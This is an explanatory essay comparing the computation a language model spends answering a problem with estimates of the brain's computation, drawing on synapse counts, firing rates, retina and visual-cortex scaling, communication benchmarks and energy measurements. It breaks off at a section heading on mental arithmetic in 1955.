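# Estimating how much computation the human brain spends on a problem, and what this means for comparing human and AI reasoning

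## What it means to measure the computation spent on one problem

Brains and computers both process information between receiving a problem and answering it. The amount of computation a trained AI system does to answer one problem is called inference-time compute. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on two decimal numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second.

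To compare human and machine reasoning, we need to know how much computation a person spends on a problem as well as how much a machine does. Researchers have tried to estimate the human figure from counts of brain cells, energy use, brain recordings and the time people take to answer. These methods give only estimates, some very rough, whereas engineers can count a machine's operations. The difference is easiest to see with a single example, a mathematics problem that takes a person ten minutes (600 seconds), which we call the ten-minute problem.

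### What a language model spends

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each often a short word or part of a word. Inside the model are its parameters, the numbers that training has set, and the model multiplies and adds with them every time it processes a token. This gives a simple approximation:

> computation per answer ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens processed

The formula includes a 2 because each active parameter contributes one multiplication and one addition per token, according to *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. It counts only active parameters because many large models are "mixture-of-experts" models, which divide their parameters into groups and use only a small fraction of the parameters for any one token, as Epoch AI explains elsewhere. The last term covers both the prompt and everything the model generates,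 which is how *A Multi-Agent Framework for Stateful Inference-Time Search* (2025) applies the formula.

Much of the text a model generates can be intermediate steps that the user never asked for. In late 2024 OpenAI released a reasoning model, which MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* describes as a new type of model. A reasoning model writes out these steps, called its reasoning trace, before it answers. Each token in the trace takes as much arithmetic as a token of the answer.

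*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives figures for two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The larger, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token. If it receives the ten-minute problem as a 200-token prompt and writes 9,800 tokens of reasoning and answer, it uses 2 × 49 billion × 10,000 = 9.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, or about 10¹⁵. The smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 13 billion active parameters, would use 2.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP for the same number of tokens. Putting all 1.6 trillion parameters into the formula would overstate the larger model's computation by a factor of about 33.

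The formula is approximate because it leaves out most of the computation for attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the ones before it. This computation grows with the length of the text, and how much the omission matters depends on the model's design. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) shows that in DeepSeek's later model, the FLOPs per output token rise by only a quarter as the text grows from about 4,000 tokens to a million. The same model uses 8 billion parameters for each prompt token and 16 billion for each output token, so prompt and output need separate terms. The total also depends on how operations are counted. DeepSeek counts an operation on 8-bit numbers as half of one on 16-bit numbers, and an operation on 4-bit numbers as a quarter.

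Engineers can get a better figure by measuring the computation. *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026) uses software to count the model's operations, mainly matrix multiplications. The total includes operations spent on wrong answers and rejected attempts, and time is measured separately. Engineers can also check such a figure afterward by repeating the run. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that a model's run repeats bit for bit when the hardware, the software and the number of requests in the batch stay the same, apart from some routines that add numbers in an unpredictable order. Commercial providers keep cruder logs. OpenAI lets customers choose a level of reasoning effort and bills the reasoning tokens as output, according to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design.

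A token count alone is a fair guide to computation within one model, which is why *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (2025) treats the two as proportional. It can mislead when comparing different models, because 10,000 tokens from DeepSeek-V4-Pro take nearly four times as much computation as 10,000 from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026), a study of human and machine effort, also calls token count a coarse proxy and suggests that the number of layers a model actually needs for each token may be a better sign of effort.

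### Training is a separate bill

All of this concerns inference, the running of a finished model. The model's parameters are set earlier, in training, when it processes an enormous amount of text and an algorithm works backward through the network, adjusting the parameters to improve the next predictions. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) puts the computation for this backward pass at about twice that of the forward pass, which produces the predictions. Inference uses only the forward pass, so a token takes about three times as much computation in training as at inference.

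DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion tokens before any later refinement. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as generating an answer, so this used roughly as much computation as 13 billion answers of 10,000 tokens each. Comparing that total with a person's ten minutes of work on a problem confuses the computation used to learn with the computation used to solve one problem. The person also had a training phase, which includes childhood, schooling and, on some views, the evolution of the brain. It belongs in the comparison only if the machine's training does too.

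Learning and solving a problem are harder to separate in a person than in a language model. An ordinary language model's parameters stay fixed while it answers. The connections in a brain change on many timescales, some short enough to matter within ten minutes, so the computation a brain spends on a problem includes some learning, though nobody knows how much.

### Why a person has no log

The brain's signalling cells are neurons. A neuron sends brief electrical pulses, or spikes, along a fibre that branches toward other cells. The junction where a branch meets another neuron is a synapse. When a spike arrives there (a synaptic event), it can trigger the release of chemicals that make the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire its own spike. The size of this effect differs between synapses and changes with experience, so synapses are the closest thing the brain has to a language model's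 parameters.

Scientific American's *The brain, solved* gives the human brain more than 86 billion neurons and about 100 trillion synapses. Even the neuron count has been disputed. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, asked whether we know the number, and Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defended the estimate against criticism of its sample size and method.

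Counting cells is still much easier than following what they do. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) is the fullest treatment of the problem. Carlsmith, a philosopher who consulted more than 30 experts, reports that instruments can follow the spikes of only a limited number of neurons at once, and that none can record all the synapses of even a single neuron together. Scanners and scalp electrodes cover far more of the brain, but their resolution is far too coarse to show individual spikes.

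Better instruments might not be enough to measure the brain's computation. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording used the standard methods of neuroscience to study a simulated 6502 microprocessor, a chip used in early home computers. They could observe and alter every part of the chip. The methods revealed interesting structure in the data but did not meaningfully describe how the chip processed information. Similarly, a record of every spike during the ten-minute problem would list physical events, and someone would still have to work out what those events computed.

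### Three factors in place of a log

Without a log, the human figure has to come from a product:

> computation on the problem ≈ capacity per second × time × share of the brain's activity that serves the problem

Capacity here is the computation the brain could do per second, in FLOP/s. The share is the fraction of that capacity, from 0 to 1, that the brain spends on the problem at hand. Carlsmith considers 10¹⁵ FLOP/s more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, though his estimates span many powers of ten. If capacity is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the ten-minute problem takes 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP with a share of 1, or 6 × 10¹⁵ with a share of one hundredth.

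Time is the factor with the best evidence, since it can be measured directly with a stopwatch. But ten minutes of response time, from seeing the problem to giving an answer, include reading the question, writing down the solution, and perhaps a minute of unrelated thought. One can correct for the unrelated thought by reducing either the time or the share of the brain's computation attributed to the problem, but doing both would subtract it twice.

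The share depends partly on which of the brain's activity we count as spent on the problem. If we count everything the brain does during the ten minutes, including vision and the control of breathing, the share is 1. We could instead count only the increase above rest, which is small when measured in energy. The total includes work that has nothing to do with mathematics, but the increase could leave out much of the work that does, because the brain is already active at rest and may redirect some of that activity to the problem.

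Capacity has the least direct evidence of the three, and its name can mislead. Many estimates of it start from neurons' average firing rate, which already reflects that most neurons are silent at any given moment. Lowering the share because most neurons are silent would therefore count that silence twice.

An estimate for a chip, like one for a brain, has to account for the share of capacity in use. When Epoch AI fitted a model of inference to tests on Nvidia chips, it found that the chips reached about 65% of their stated maximum FLOP/s even in stages where arithmetic was the bottleneck. While a language model generates text, the bottleneck is usually moving data from memory, and much of the arithmetic hardware sits idle. Multiplying capacity by time would therefore overstate how much computation the chip had done. An engineer can correct this error for a chip by counting the operations.

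### Events, steps and resources

People who ask how much computation a problem takes may mean different things. Some want a count of physical events, such as spikes and synaptic events in a brain or transistor switches in a chip. Others want a count of the steps in the mental procedure, such as trying a substitution, checking a case or carrying a digit. The ten-minute problem might take a few dozen of these steps but an enormous number of synaptic events. An employer may care only about the energy, time and money used.

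Time, mental steps and FLOPs are different measures, and one can change while another stays the same. Two students who follow the same textbook method go through the same steps, though one may take twice as long. Faster memory lets a language model finish sooner without reducing the number of FLOPs. Applying a finding about one measure to another therefore requires an argument that links them, and evidence that a problem takes many mental steps is not by itself evidence about FLOPs.

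Each count also depends on what the analyst treats as a basic operation, which is why Carlsmith points out that "operations per second" has no generic meaning. Ion channels, the gates in a neuron's membrane, open and close far more often than spikes arrive at synapses, so an analyst who counts synaptic events has to explain why they stop at that level.

The brain may not have a single algorithm whose steps we could count. The vision scientist David Marr distinguished the task a system performs, the algorithm it uses, and the physical parts that carry the algorithm out. If the brain had one algorithm in this sense, its steps would be the natural thing to count, but Carlsmith doubts that even a manufactured chip has just one. His example is the 6502 chip running the video game Donkey Kong. An engineer who wanted to reproduce how the chip does this could copy every transistor, only the logic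 gates, or only the larger units that add numbers, and each choice would need a different number of FLOPs.

### What "equivalent to the brain" could mean

The same difficulty affects the most quoted kind of figure in this field, the FLOP/s "equivalent" to the human brain. Carlsmith explains it with an analogy. Suppose you want to know whether you have enough bricks to build a bridge across a river, but the only bridge you can study is made of steel. You could work out how many bricks would do the job of a given amount of steel and conclude that 100,000 are enough. That would be useful to know, though a cleverer design might need far fewer. But if someone asks how many bricks are *equivalent* to the steel bridge, you can't answer until they say more about what they want to know.

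He sorts the things people might want to know into four readings:

1. The FLOP/s sufficient to perform the brain's tasks by any method whatever.
2. The FLOP/s sufficient to perform them in a way that resembles how the brain does it.
3. The FLOP/s sufficient for a system that some specified process, such as human engineering or something like evolution, could actually produce.
4. A figure that comes from some other analogy with computers, such as the number of operations the brain performs per second.

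The search for a minimum under "any method whatever" has the same limits as the bridge example. Studying a brain can show that some amount of computation is enough, but it reveals little about how much less the best possible method would need. Neuroscience becomes relevant again if the method must resemble the brain, but then we have to specify how much resemblance is required. Carlsmith imagines a program that divides its work between two hemispheres as the brain does, then handles everything inside each hemisphere as efficiently as possible. It is hard to say whether that program counts as brain-like, and any cut-off looks arbitrary.

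The most relevant question for AI forecasts is what engineers could actually build, but the answer depends as much on training methods and data as on brains. Carlsmith thinks most analogies with computers reduce to one of the other readings. He finds one promising, which is the FLOP/s needed for the most demanding useful task that anyone could program the brain to do. Applied to a real chip, this concept gives the chip's actual FLOP/s, which many rival concepts do not. For a brain, though, one must decide what counts as programming. Presumably, teaching a person by talking to them counts but rebuilding their neurons does not.

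Carlsmith gives up on equivalence and asks how much computation per second would be enough for any cognitive task the brain can do, given the right software and ample memory. His estimate is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Multiplying this by 600 seconds gives the computation that would probably be enough to run a stand-in for the entire brain for ten minutes. The language model's 10¹⁵ FLOP is an approximate count of the operations a chip carries out, so the ratio of the two figures compares computation that would probably be enough with computation actually performed.

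The gap between the budget and what the problem requires may be small for some tasks. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whom Carlsmith interviewed, expected the brain to perform at least some tasks nearly optimally while using most of its resources on them. Carlsmith did not investigate the claim. Mathematics, at least at the level of arithmetic, does not look like the most promising area in which to find such tasks. A person may need several minutes to multiply two eight-digit numbers mentally, while a pocket calculator does it at once with a tiny fraction of the hardware.

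## Estimates of the whole brain's capacity

Most estimates of the brain's capacity start from its synapses. The researcher estimates how many synaptic events happen each second, then decides how much arithmetic a computer would need to reproduce the effect of each one:

> capacity in FLOP/s ≈ number of synapses × average spikes per second × FLOPs per synaptic event

Carlsmith calls this the mechanistic method, because the goal is to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to reproduce what the brain can do. All the inputs are uncertain, and the last depends partly on judgement.

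### Counting synaptic events

Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, thought that the usual measures of computer speed did not quite suit a brain and proposed counting synapse operations per second. His simplest calculation multiplies 10¹⁵ synapses by about 10 operations per second each, giving 10¹⁶ operations per second. To avoid guessing the firing rate, he also estimated the energy a spike uses to travel a given distance and the number of synapses it passes on the way, which gave about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. These figures can be read as FLOP/s only if one FLOP is enough to represent one synapse operation.

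Carlsmith uses much lower firing rates, from 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. Neurons can fire more than 100 times a second at their peak, but recordings from living animals mostly show averages between 0.01 and 10. These averages may be too high, because electrodes tend to pick up the active cells. On one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex are nearly silent. Spikes also use energy, and a calculation from the energy supply of the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, gives an average of 0.16 spikes per second there. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, Carlsmith's rates give 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synaptic events per second.

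Carlsmith estimates that each event needs between 1 and 100 FLOPs. The low estimate assumes that a program can reproduce a spike's effect with one addition, by adding the strength of the synapse to the voltage of the receiving neuron. The addition need not be precise, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be enough. The high estimate covers the way a synapse's effect builds up and fades over some milliseconds, for which Sarpeshkar (2010) allows 40 FLOPs, and leaves a margin for whatever else the simple model omits.

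| Estimate | Synapses | Spikes per second | Computation per synaptic event | Result per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle | 10¹⁵ | 10 | 1 synapse operation | 10¹⁶ operations |
| Carlsmith, low | 10¹⁴ | 0.1 | 1 FLOP | 10¹³ FLOP |
| Carlsmith, high | 10¹⁵ | 1 | 100 FLOPs | 10¹⁷ FLOP |

Carlsmith's high figure is 10,000 times his low one. The number of synapses accounts for a factor of 10, the firing rate for another 10, and the FLOPs per synaptic event for the remaining 100. Better counts of cells and spikes would therefore leave much of the uncertainty in place, because the FLOPs per synaptic event depend on how much of what happens at a synapse matters.

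Carlsmith lists nine older estimates that multiply the number of synapses by firing rates. The results range from about 10¹² to 10¹⁷, in various units, and Carlsmith finds that they differ mainly because the estimates assume different values for those two numbers. Bostrom (1998), for example, assumed 100 spikes per second, which Carlsmith considers too high. Because all nine count synaptic events, they are not nine separate pieces of evidence, and all would be poor guides if synaptic events are the wrong thing to count.

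### Deciding when a neuron fires

A program that imitates the brain also has to compute when each neuron fires. This may add a significant amount of computation, even though there are thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, because a simulation may have to update every neuron 1,000 times a second or more. In Carlsmith's budget, a synapse requires computation only when a spike arrives.

The computation needed for firing decisions depends on the model of the neuron. For 10¹¹ neurons, the simple on-off rule common in artificial networks takes about 10¹³ FLOP/s if the program applies it every 10 milliseconds. A model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, which reproduces many known firing patterns, needs 13 FLOPs per millisecond for each neuron, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in total. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which describes the electric currents across a neuron's membrane, needs 120 FLOPs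 per neuron for every tenth of a millisecond, or about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin-Huxley model is more detailed than the brain's tasks require, so the computation for firing decisions falls within the range he already had.

Counting no computation for idle synapses greatly lowers the estimate. Some brain simulations update every synapse at every step, whether or not a spike has arrived. With one-millisecond steps and one FLOP per update, these updates alone would take 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

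### How the level of detail changes the estimate

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) show how far the answer can move when the level of detail changes. They estimated the computation needed for whole brain emulation, which means copying a particular brain in software. Carlsmith reports these figures from their work:

| What the program models | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Average activity in populations of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
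| A network of individual spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ |
| The metabolome, the small molecules in the cells' chemistry | 10²⁵ |
| The states of protein complexes | 10²⁷ |
| The random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ |

The table spans 28 powers of ten, but nobody proposes that doing algebra requires tracking single molecules. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on emulation, most participants expected the right level of detail to lie between spiking neurons and the metabolome. The table's figures for those levels are above Carlsmith's range. However, the participants may not represent neuroscientists as a whole, and copying a brain may take more detail than matching its performance. Carlsmith also considers the table's figures very rough, and thinks the one for spiking neurons does not follow from the method used for other figures in it.

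Researchers cannot yet settle the right level of detail by experiment. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations, and lack of computing power did not seem to be the main obstacle. The experts he interviewed relied on different starting assumptions. Some trusted simple models unless there was strong reason to add detail, while others assumed that the biological detail mattered until someone showed that a simplification captured everything important.

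### Computation in dendrites

The most disputed detail concerns dendrites, the branching extensions on which a neuron receives most of its input. Dendrites can produce their own spikes, and two inputs to the same branch can have a combined effect different from their sum. Simple models leave this out and treat dendrites as wires that carry signals to the cell body, which adds the signals up.

Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to the funder of Carlsmith's work, argued that processing within a neuron's branches need not add much computation. Suppose a neuron uses 1,000 FLOPs to add up 1,000 inputs and 10 more to apply one further operation, for a total of 1,010. If ten branches instead each add 100 inputs and apply their own 10-FLOP operation, and the cell body then adds the ten results and applies a final 10-FLOP operation, the total rises only to 1,120. A neuron cannot have more such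 branches than inputs, so the total can grow by a factor of about 11 at most.

This argument works best for a program that already processes every input at every time step. Carlsmith's budget includes computation for an input only when a spike arrives. A neuron with 1,000 synapses that each receive one spike a second has, on average, one synaptic event per millisecond. If the program must also compute 100 branches every millisecond, the branches will take far more computation than the synaptic event, and the total could rise a hundredfold or more.

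In work first released in 2019 and published in 2021, David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London found signs that a single neuron may be very hard to imitate. They fed random synaptic input to a detailed computer simulation of a layer 5 pyramidal cell, a type of neuron in the cortex, and trained artificial networks to predict the simulated cell's output millisecond by millisecond. In the 2020 version, which Carlsmith discusses, simpler networks did not fit well, but one with seven layers and 128 channels per layer did. It scored 0.991 at predicting spikes, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, and accounted for 94.6% of the variation in voltage at the cell body.

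The researchers then removed the currents that flow through NMDA receptors and trained networks on the altered cell. A network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was now enough. The difficulty therefore seems to come from these receptors rather than from the general detail of the simulation.

Carlsmith calculates that the seven-layer network performs about 10 million multiplications and as many additions for each millisecond of the cell's activity, or 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. If each of 10¹¹ neurons needed such a network, the brain would take 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, which is 20,000 times the top of his range.

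There are several reasons to doubt this total. The researchers expected that a smaller network might do the same job. They also required millisecond accuracy, which the brain's tasks may not need. The total also treats every neuron as a pyramidal cell, although about 50 billion are cerebellar granule cells, which have comparatively few synapses. Counting only the roughly 16 billion neurons in the cortex would give about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, which is still very high.

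A more basic objection is that something can be hard to predict without being good at computing. Carlsmith points out that predicting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, but a hurricane cannot do what a supercomputer does. Beniaguev and his colleagues suggested a direct test: teaching a real neuron to do something that a seven-layer network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that a neuron has far more capacity than the simple models imply. Paul Christiano was very sceptical that a single neuron could do it.

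Smaller models have also imitated simulated neurons with some success. Carlsmith lists a two-layer network from 2003 that explained 94% of the variance in the responses of one simulated pyramidal cell, and a model from 2018 that predicted the voltage of another with more than 90% accuracy using a single dendritic operation. These results suggest that the computation needed to imitate a neuron depends heavily on what counts as a good imitation. They do not show that a small network could have replaced the seven-layer one, because these studies used different cells, inputs and standards of accuracy.

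Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, asked instead whether dendrites make a network better at a task. They replaced the units of ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, with units that had 4, 16 or 64 dendritic branches, and used fewer of them to keep the amount of arithmetic the same. The branched networks performed about as well as the original as long as they kept at least a quarter of its units. The result also held after the researchers removed 85% of the parameters.

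Wu and colleagues conclude that dendrites help mainly by reducing communication, because a network with fewer units sends fewer signals between them. If real dendrites work in a similar way, an elaborate dendritic tree does not by itself justify a higher estimate of computation per synapse. But the branches in this study only add up their inputs and apply a fixed operation. They lack the NMDA receptors and millisecond timing that caused the difficulty for Beniaguev and his colleagues, so the high estimate remains possible.

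### Learning and other chemical signals

Learning could also raise the figure. In the simplest models, a synapse grows stronger or weaker according to the activity of the neurons on either side, and each update takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOPs. Training an artificial network takes only two or three times as much computation per step as running it. Carlsmith therefore thinks that 1 to 100 FLOPs per synaptic event would probably cover learning, though he counts learning among his largest uncertainties. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested to him that the brain may adjust its ion channels as well as its synapses. This would take considerably more computation, because ion channels far outnumber synapses.

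An estimate of the computation used on the ten-minute problem can leave out the slowest kinds of learning. In one study of adult mice, only 3% to 5% of dendritic spines, the small outgrowths that carry many synapses, appeared or disappeared over two weeks. The estimate should include changes in synaptic strength that last from a fraction of a second to a few seconds, because they may help a person keep an intermediate result in mind.

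The brain also sends chemical signals outside synapses. Neuropeptides, for example, drift through the space between cells and act on whole groups of neurons. They can change behaviour considerably but may add little to the computation, because they are slow and rare. By one estimate, a nerve ending fires about 400 times for each packet of neuropeptides it releases. Glia, the brain's other main type of cell, are about as numerous as neurons and seem to take some part in processing information. If a glial cell took as much computation to model as a neuron, including glia would probably increase the total by less than a factor of two.

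### Reasons the figure may be too high

Neurons are noisy, and the brain seems to use many of them to do what one reliable component could do. Wärnberg and Kumar (2017) suggest that about ten variables can describe most of the activity in a local network of thousands of neurons. A program that tracked those variables instead of every cell might need less than 10¹³ FLOP/s. Carlsmith did not estimate how much less, and put this question at the top of his list for further research.

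He also applies the mechanistic method to a machine whose capacity we know. Nvidia's V100 chip has about 20 billion transistors and runs at about a billion cycles per second. Someone who did not understand the chip might count one FLOP per transistor per cycle and estimate 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times the chip's actual capacity of about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Counting synaptic events could overestimate the brain's capacity in the same way if synapses are more like transistors than like whole arithmetic units. We do not know which they resemble, so the example does not give us a correction factor for the brain.

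Some people born without a cerebellum reportedly had nearly normal intelligence, which might be a reason to leave it out of an estimate, though the reports are disputed. The cerebellum holds about 80% of the brain's neurons, but it makes up only about 10% of the brain's mass and perhaps a similarly small part of its synapses, so leaving it out would hardly change an estimate that starts from synapses.

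Carlsmith finds the reasons for a lower figure more convincing than those for a higher one, but he acknowledges that the way he chose his experts may have favoured people who lean toward low estimates.

### Scaling up from the eye and the visual cortex

Another approach, which Carlsmith calls the functional method, starts with a part of the brain whose job a machine can already do. It takes the amount of computation the machine uses and scales that up to the whole brain, without modeling neurons.

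The best-known example comes from Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, who started with the retina, the layer of neural tissue at the back of the eye. About a million ganglion cells carry the retina's output to the brain. Moravec knew from his work on robot vision that detecting an edge or a movement took about 100 calculations, and he assumed that each cell's patch of the image needed ten detections a second:

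> 1,000,000 cells × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 10⁹ calculations per second

He took the brain to be about 75,000 times as heavy as the retina, rounded this to 100,000, and arrived at 10¹⁴ calculations per second for the whole brain. Scaling the same starting figure by number of neurons or synapses instead of mass can give anything from 10¹² to 10¹⁵, because the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina and up to a million times as many synapses.

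The starting figure is also in doubt. The retina does more than detect edges and movement. For example, it anticipates where a moving object will be and adjusts to changes in light. Researchers have since trained neural networks to predict the spikes of ganglion cells directly, and Carlsmith estimates that two of these networks would need 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a whole retina. Scaled up in the same ways, these estimates give 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the brain.

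These networks may do more arithmetic than the retina's function requires. One of them needs about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to predict the output of 2,500 cells that respond to an image of 50 by 50 pixels. A different network can classify ten larger colour images a second using about half as many FLOP/s. Even a perfect figure for the retina might not apply to the rest of the brain, because the retina probably changes less with experience and has fewer feedback connections.

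For the visual cortex, Carlsmith starts with EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts images into 1,000 categories with roughly human accuracy. It takes about 10⁹ FLOP per image, and people can recognise about ten images a second, so matching their speed takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. His middle estimate goes on as follows:

1. People cope better than the network with unfamiliar images, so he multiplies its computation by 100, which gives 10¹² FLOP/s.
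2. He supposes that this kind of recognition uses 1% of the visual cortex's capacity.
3. He puts the visual cortex at 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, so recognition uses 0.01% to 0.1% of the whole brain.
4. Dividing 10¹² by these fractions gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

Other assumptions give results from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷. This range is close to the one estimated from synapses, but the agreement means little because Carlsmith admits that he largely made up the percentages and multipliers.

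It may not make sense to ask what percentage of the visual cortex an image classifier replaces. A mouse's movements predict activity in its primary visual cortex, so the area handles more than visual input. In one study of 307 neurons in the primary visual cortex of monkeys, the image explained more than 15% of the variation in firing for only about half the cells. Carlsmith compares the question to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. He gives the functional method less weight than the synapse count for these reasons, and treats the visual cortex figures only as weak evidence that his main range is not far too low.

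### Comparing communication

A computer with plenty of arithmetic capacity can still be slow if it cannot move data fast enough. *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* (Grace, 2015), from the research group AI Impacts, therefore compares brains and computers by communication, using a benchmark that measures how many links in a network a computer can follow per second. In the brain, each synapse counts as a link, and each synaptic event counts as following one. With 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses and 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, the brain would follow between 1.8 × 10¹³ and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ links per second. The best computer on the benchmark in 2015, a supercomputer called Sequoia, followed 2.3 × 10¹³ per second.

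To convert this to FLOP/s, AI Impacts looked at eight leading supercomputers and found that each had about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for every link it could follow per second. If the brain had the same ratio, its capacity would be about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

This estimate is less independent of the mechanistic method than it looks, because both use the same synapse counts and firing rates. But it allows 500 to 600 FLOPs per synaptic event instead of 1 to 100. The higher figure reflects how engineers design supercomputers. The best balance between communication and arithmetic varies from task to task, and the balance in computers has changed over time. Evolution also worked under different constraints from those engineers face. Carlsmith did not check the estimate closely and gives it little weight.

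Comparing the brain with a V100 chip gives very different estimates of its capacity depending on the measure used. Christiano estimated that neurons send about 10¹¹ bytes per second to their neighbours, while a V100 can move about 10¹² bytes per second to and from its memory. If the brain is no better at arithmetic than at communication, relative to a V100, its capacity might be 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less. Comparing memory gives a much higher estimate. Storing the brain's synaptic strengths at one byte per synapse would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, which together could perform at least 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

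Sharing memory among many copies of a brain could reduce the hardware each copy needs. In the discussion of *Brain efficiency*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, its author argues that about 1,000 graphics chips are already roughly powerful enough to run 1,000 instances of one brain-sized network, or one instance per chip. This does not imply that one chip could run one brain on its own, because the instances all use the same network. The author also says that the algorithms needed to build such a network are still missing.

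### What this gives for the ten-minute problem

If we charge the whole brain to the ten-minute problem, we multiply its capacity by 600 seconds:

| Assumed capacity | Computation in ten minutes |
|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s, the low end of Carlsmith's main range | 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which he thinks is more likely than not enough | 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the high end of his main range | 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |

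The main range therefore runs from 6 × 10¹⁵ to 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Carlsmith finds this range plausible but does not claim that the answer must lie inside it. He thinks there is a less than 10% chance that matching the brain requires more than 10²¹ FLOP/s, partly because of physical limits on what the brain's energy supply could support. A rate of 10²¹ FLOP/s would come to 6 × 10²³ FLOP over ten minutes.

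None of these totals measures how much computation the person used on the problem. The calculation includes only the length of the attempt, so it would give the same total for ten minutes of daydreaming, for a student who solved the problem in ten minutes, and for one who gave up after ten minutes. The firing rates are long-run averages, many of them from animals, and none come from people doing mathematics. If the person used one hundredth of the total, the range would fall to between 6 × 10¹³ and 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, but we cannot check that share by counting synapses.

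The problem may also need much less computation than the brain has available. Carlsmith was estimating a budget large enough for anything a brain can do, including surgery and calligraphy, but a program for the ten-minute problem has to do only one piece of mathematics. It could therefore need less than the low estimate of 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. The high estimate of 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP is not a firm ceiling, because a model using that much computation could still fail to match the brain if it left out something important about neurons.

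## Measurements of the energy used in thinking

Estimates based on counts of synapses and spikes are the same for a person doing mathematics as for one who is daydreaming. Energy measurements might distinguish the two, because researchers can compare how much energy a living person's brain uses at rest and at work. The total energy the brain uses while a person works on a problem is large for an organ of its size, but the extra energy it uses compared with rest is so small that some researchers have looked for it and found none.

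The brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but accounts for about 20% of the energy the body uses at rest. *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025) puts the brain's power use at about 17 watts, and 20 watts is the usual round figure. Brain cells use glucose and oxygen to make ATP, the molecule that powers most of their work. The glucose and oxygen reach the cells through some 400 miles of fine blood vessels, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think* (2025). Because the brain stores very little energy, its supply has to keep up with its use, so researchers can track the supply to estimate how much energy the brain is using.

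### How researchers measure it

The oldest method of measuring the whole brain's oxygen use relies on nitrous oxide. A person breathes a little of the gas while researchers sample the blood entering and leaving the brain. They calculate blood flow from how quickly the gas builds up, then multiply it by the amount of oxygen the blood loses on the way through to get the brain's oxygen use. The result is a single average over about ten minutes and doesn't show which regions used the oxygen.

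Positron emission tomography (PET) can show which brain regions take up glucose. Researchers inject a radioactive substance similar enough to glucose that cells absorb it and start breaking it down. The breakdown stops after an early step, so the substance stays in the cell, and the scanner detects where it has collected. PET therefore measures how much glucose cells take in, but not what happens to it in the later steps, which produce nearly all of the roughly 30 molecules of ATP that a cell gets from one molecule of glucose. Traditional PET also gives a single image that adds up all the uptake since the injection. A newer version tracks uptake in intervals of less than a minute.

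Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects changes in the oxygen content of the blood. When a brain region becomes more active, its blood flow rises by more than its oxygen use, so the blood there ends up with more oxygen. The signal comes from this mismatch and doesn't directly measure energy use in joules. Jamadar and colleagues point out that researchers still do not fully understand how the mismatch arises. The method is much better at showing where activity changes than how much energy the change uses.

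Whole-body calorimetry avoids these problems by measuring a person's total energy use, usually from the gases they breathe in and out. The total includes all the energy the brain uses, by whatever chemical route, but also the energy used in fidgeting. A 5% rise in the brain's energy use raises the body's total by only 1%, which a slight change in posture could hide.

### Mental arithmetic in 1955

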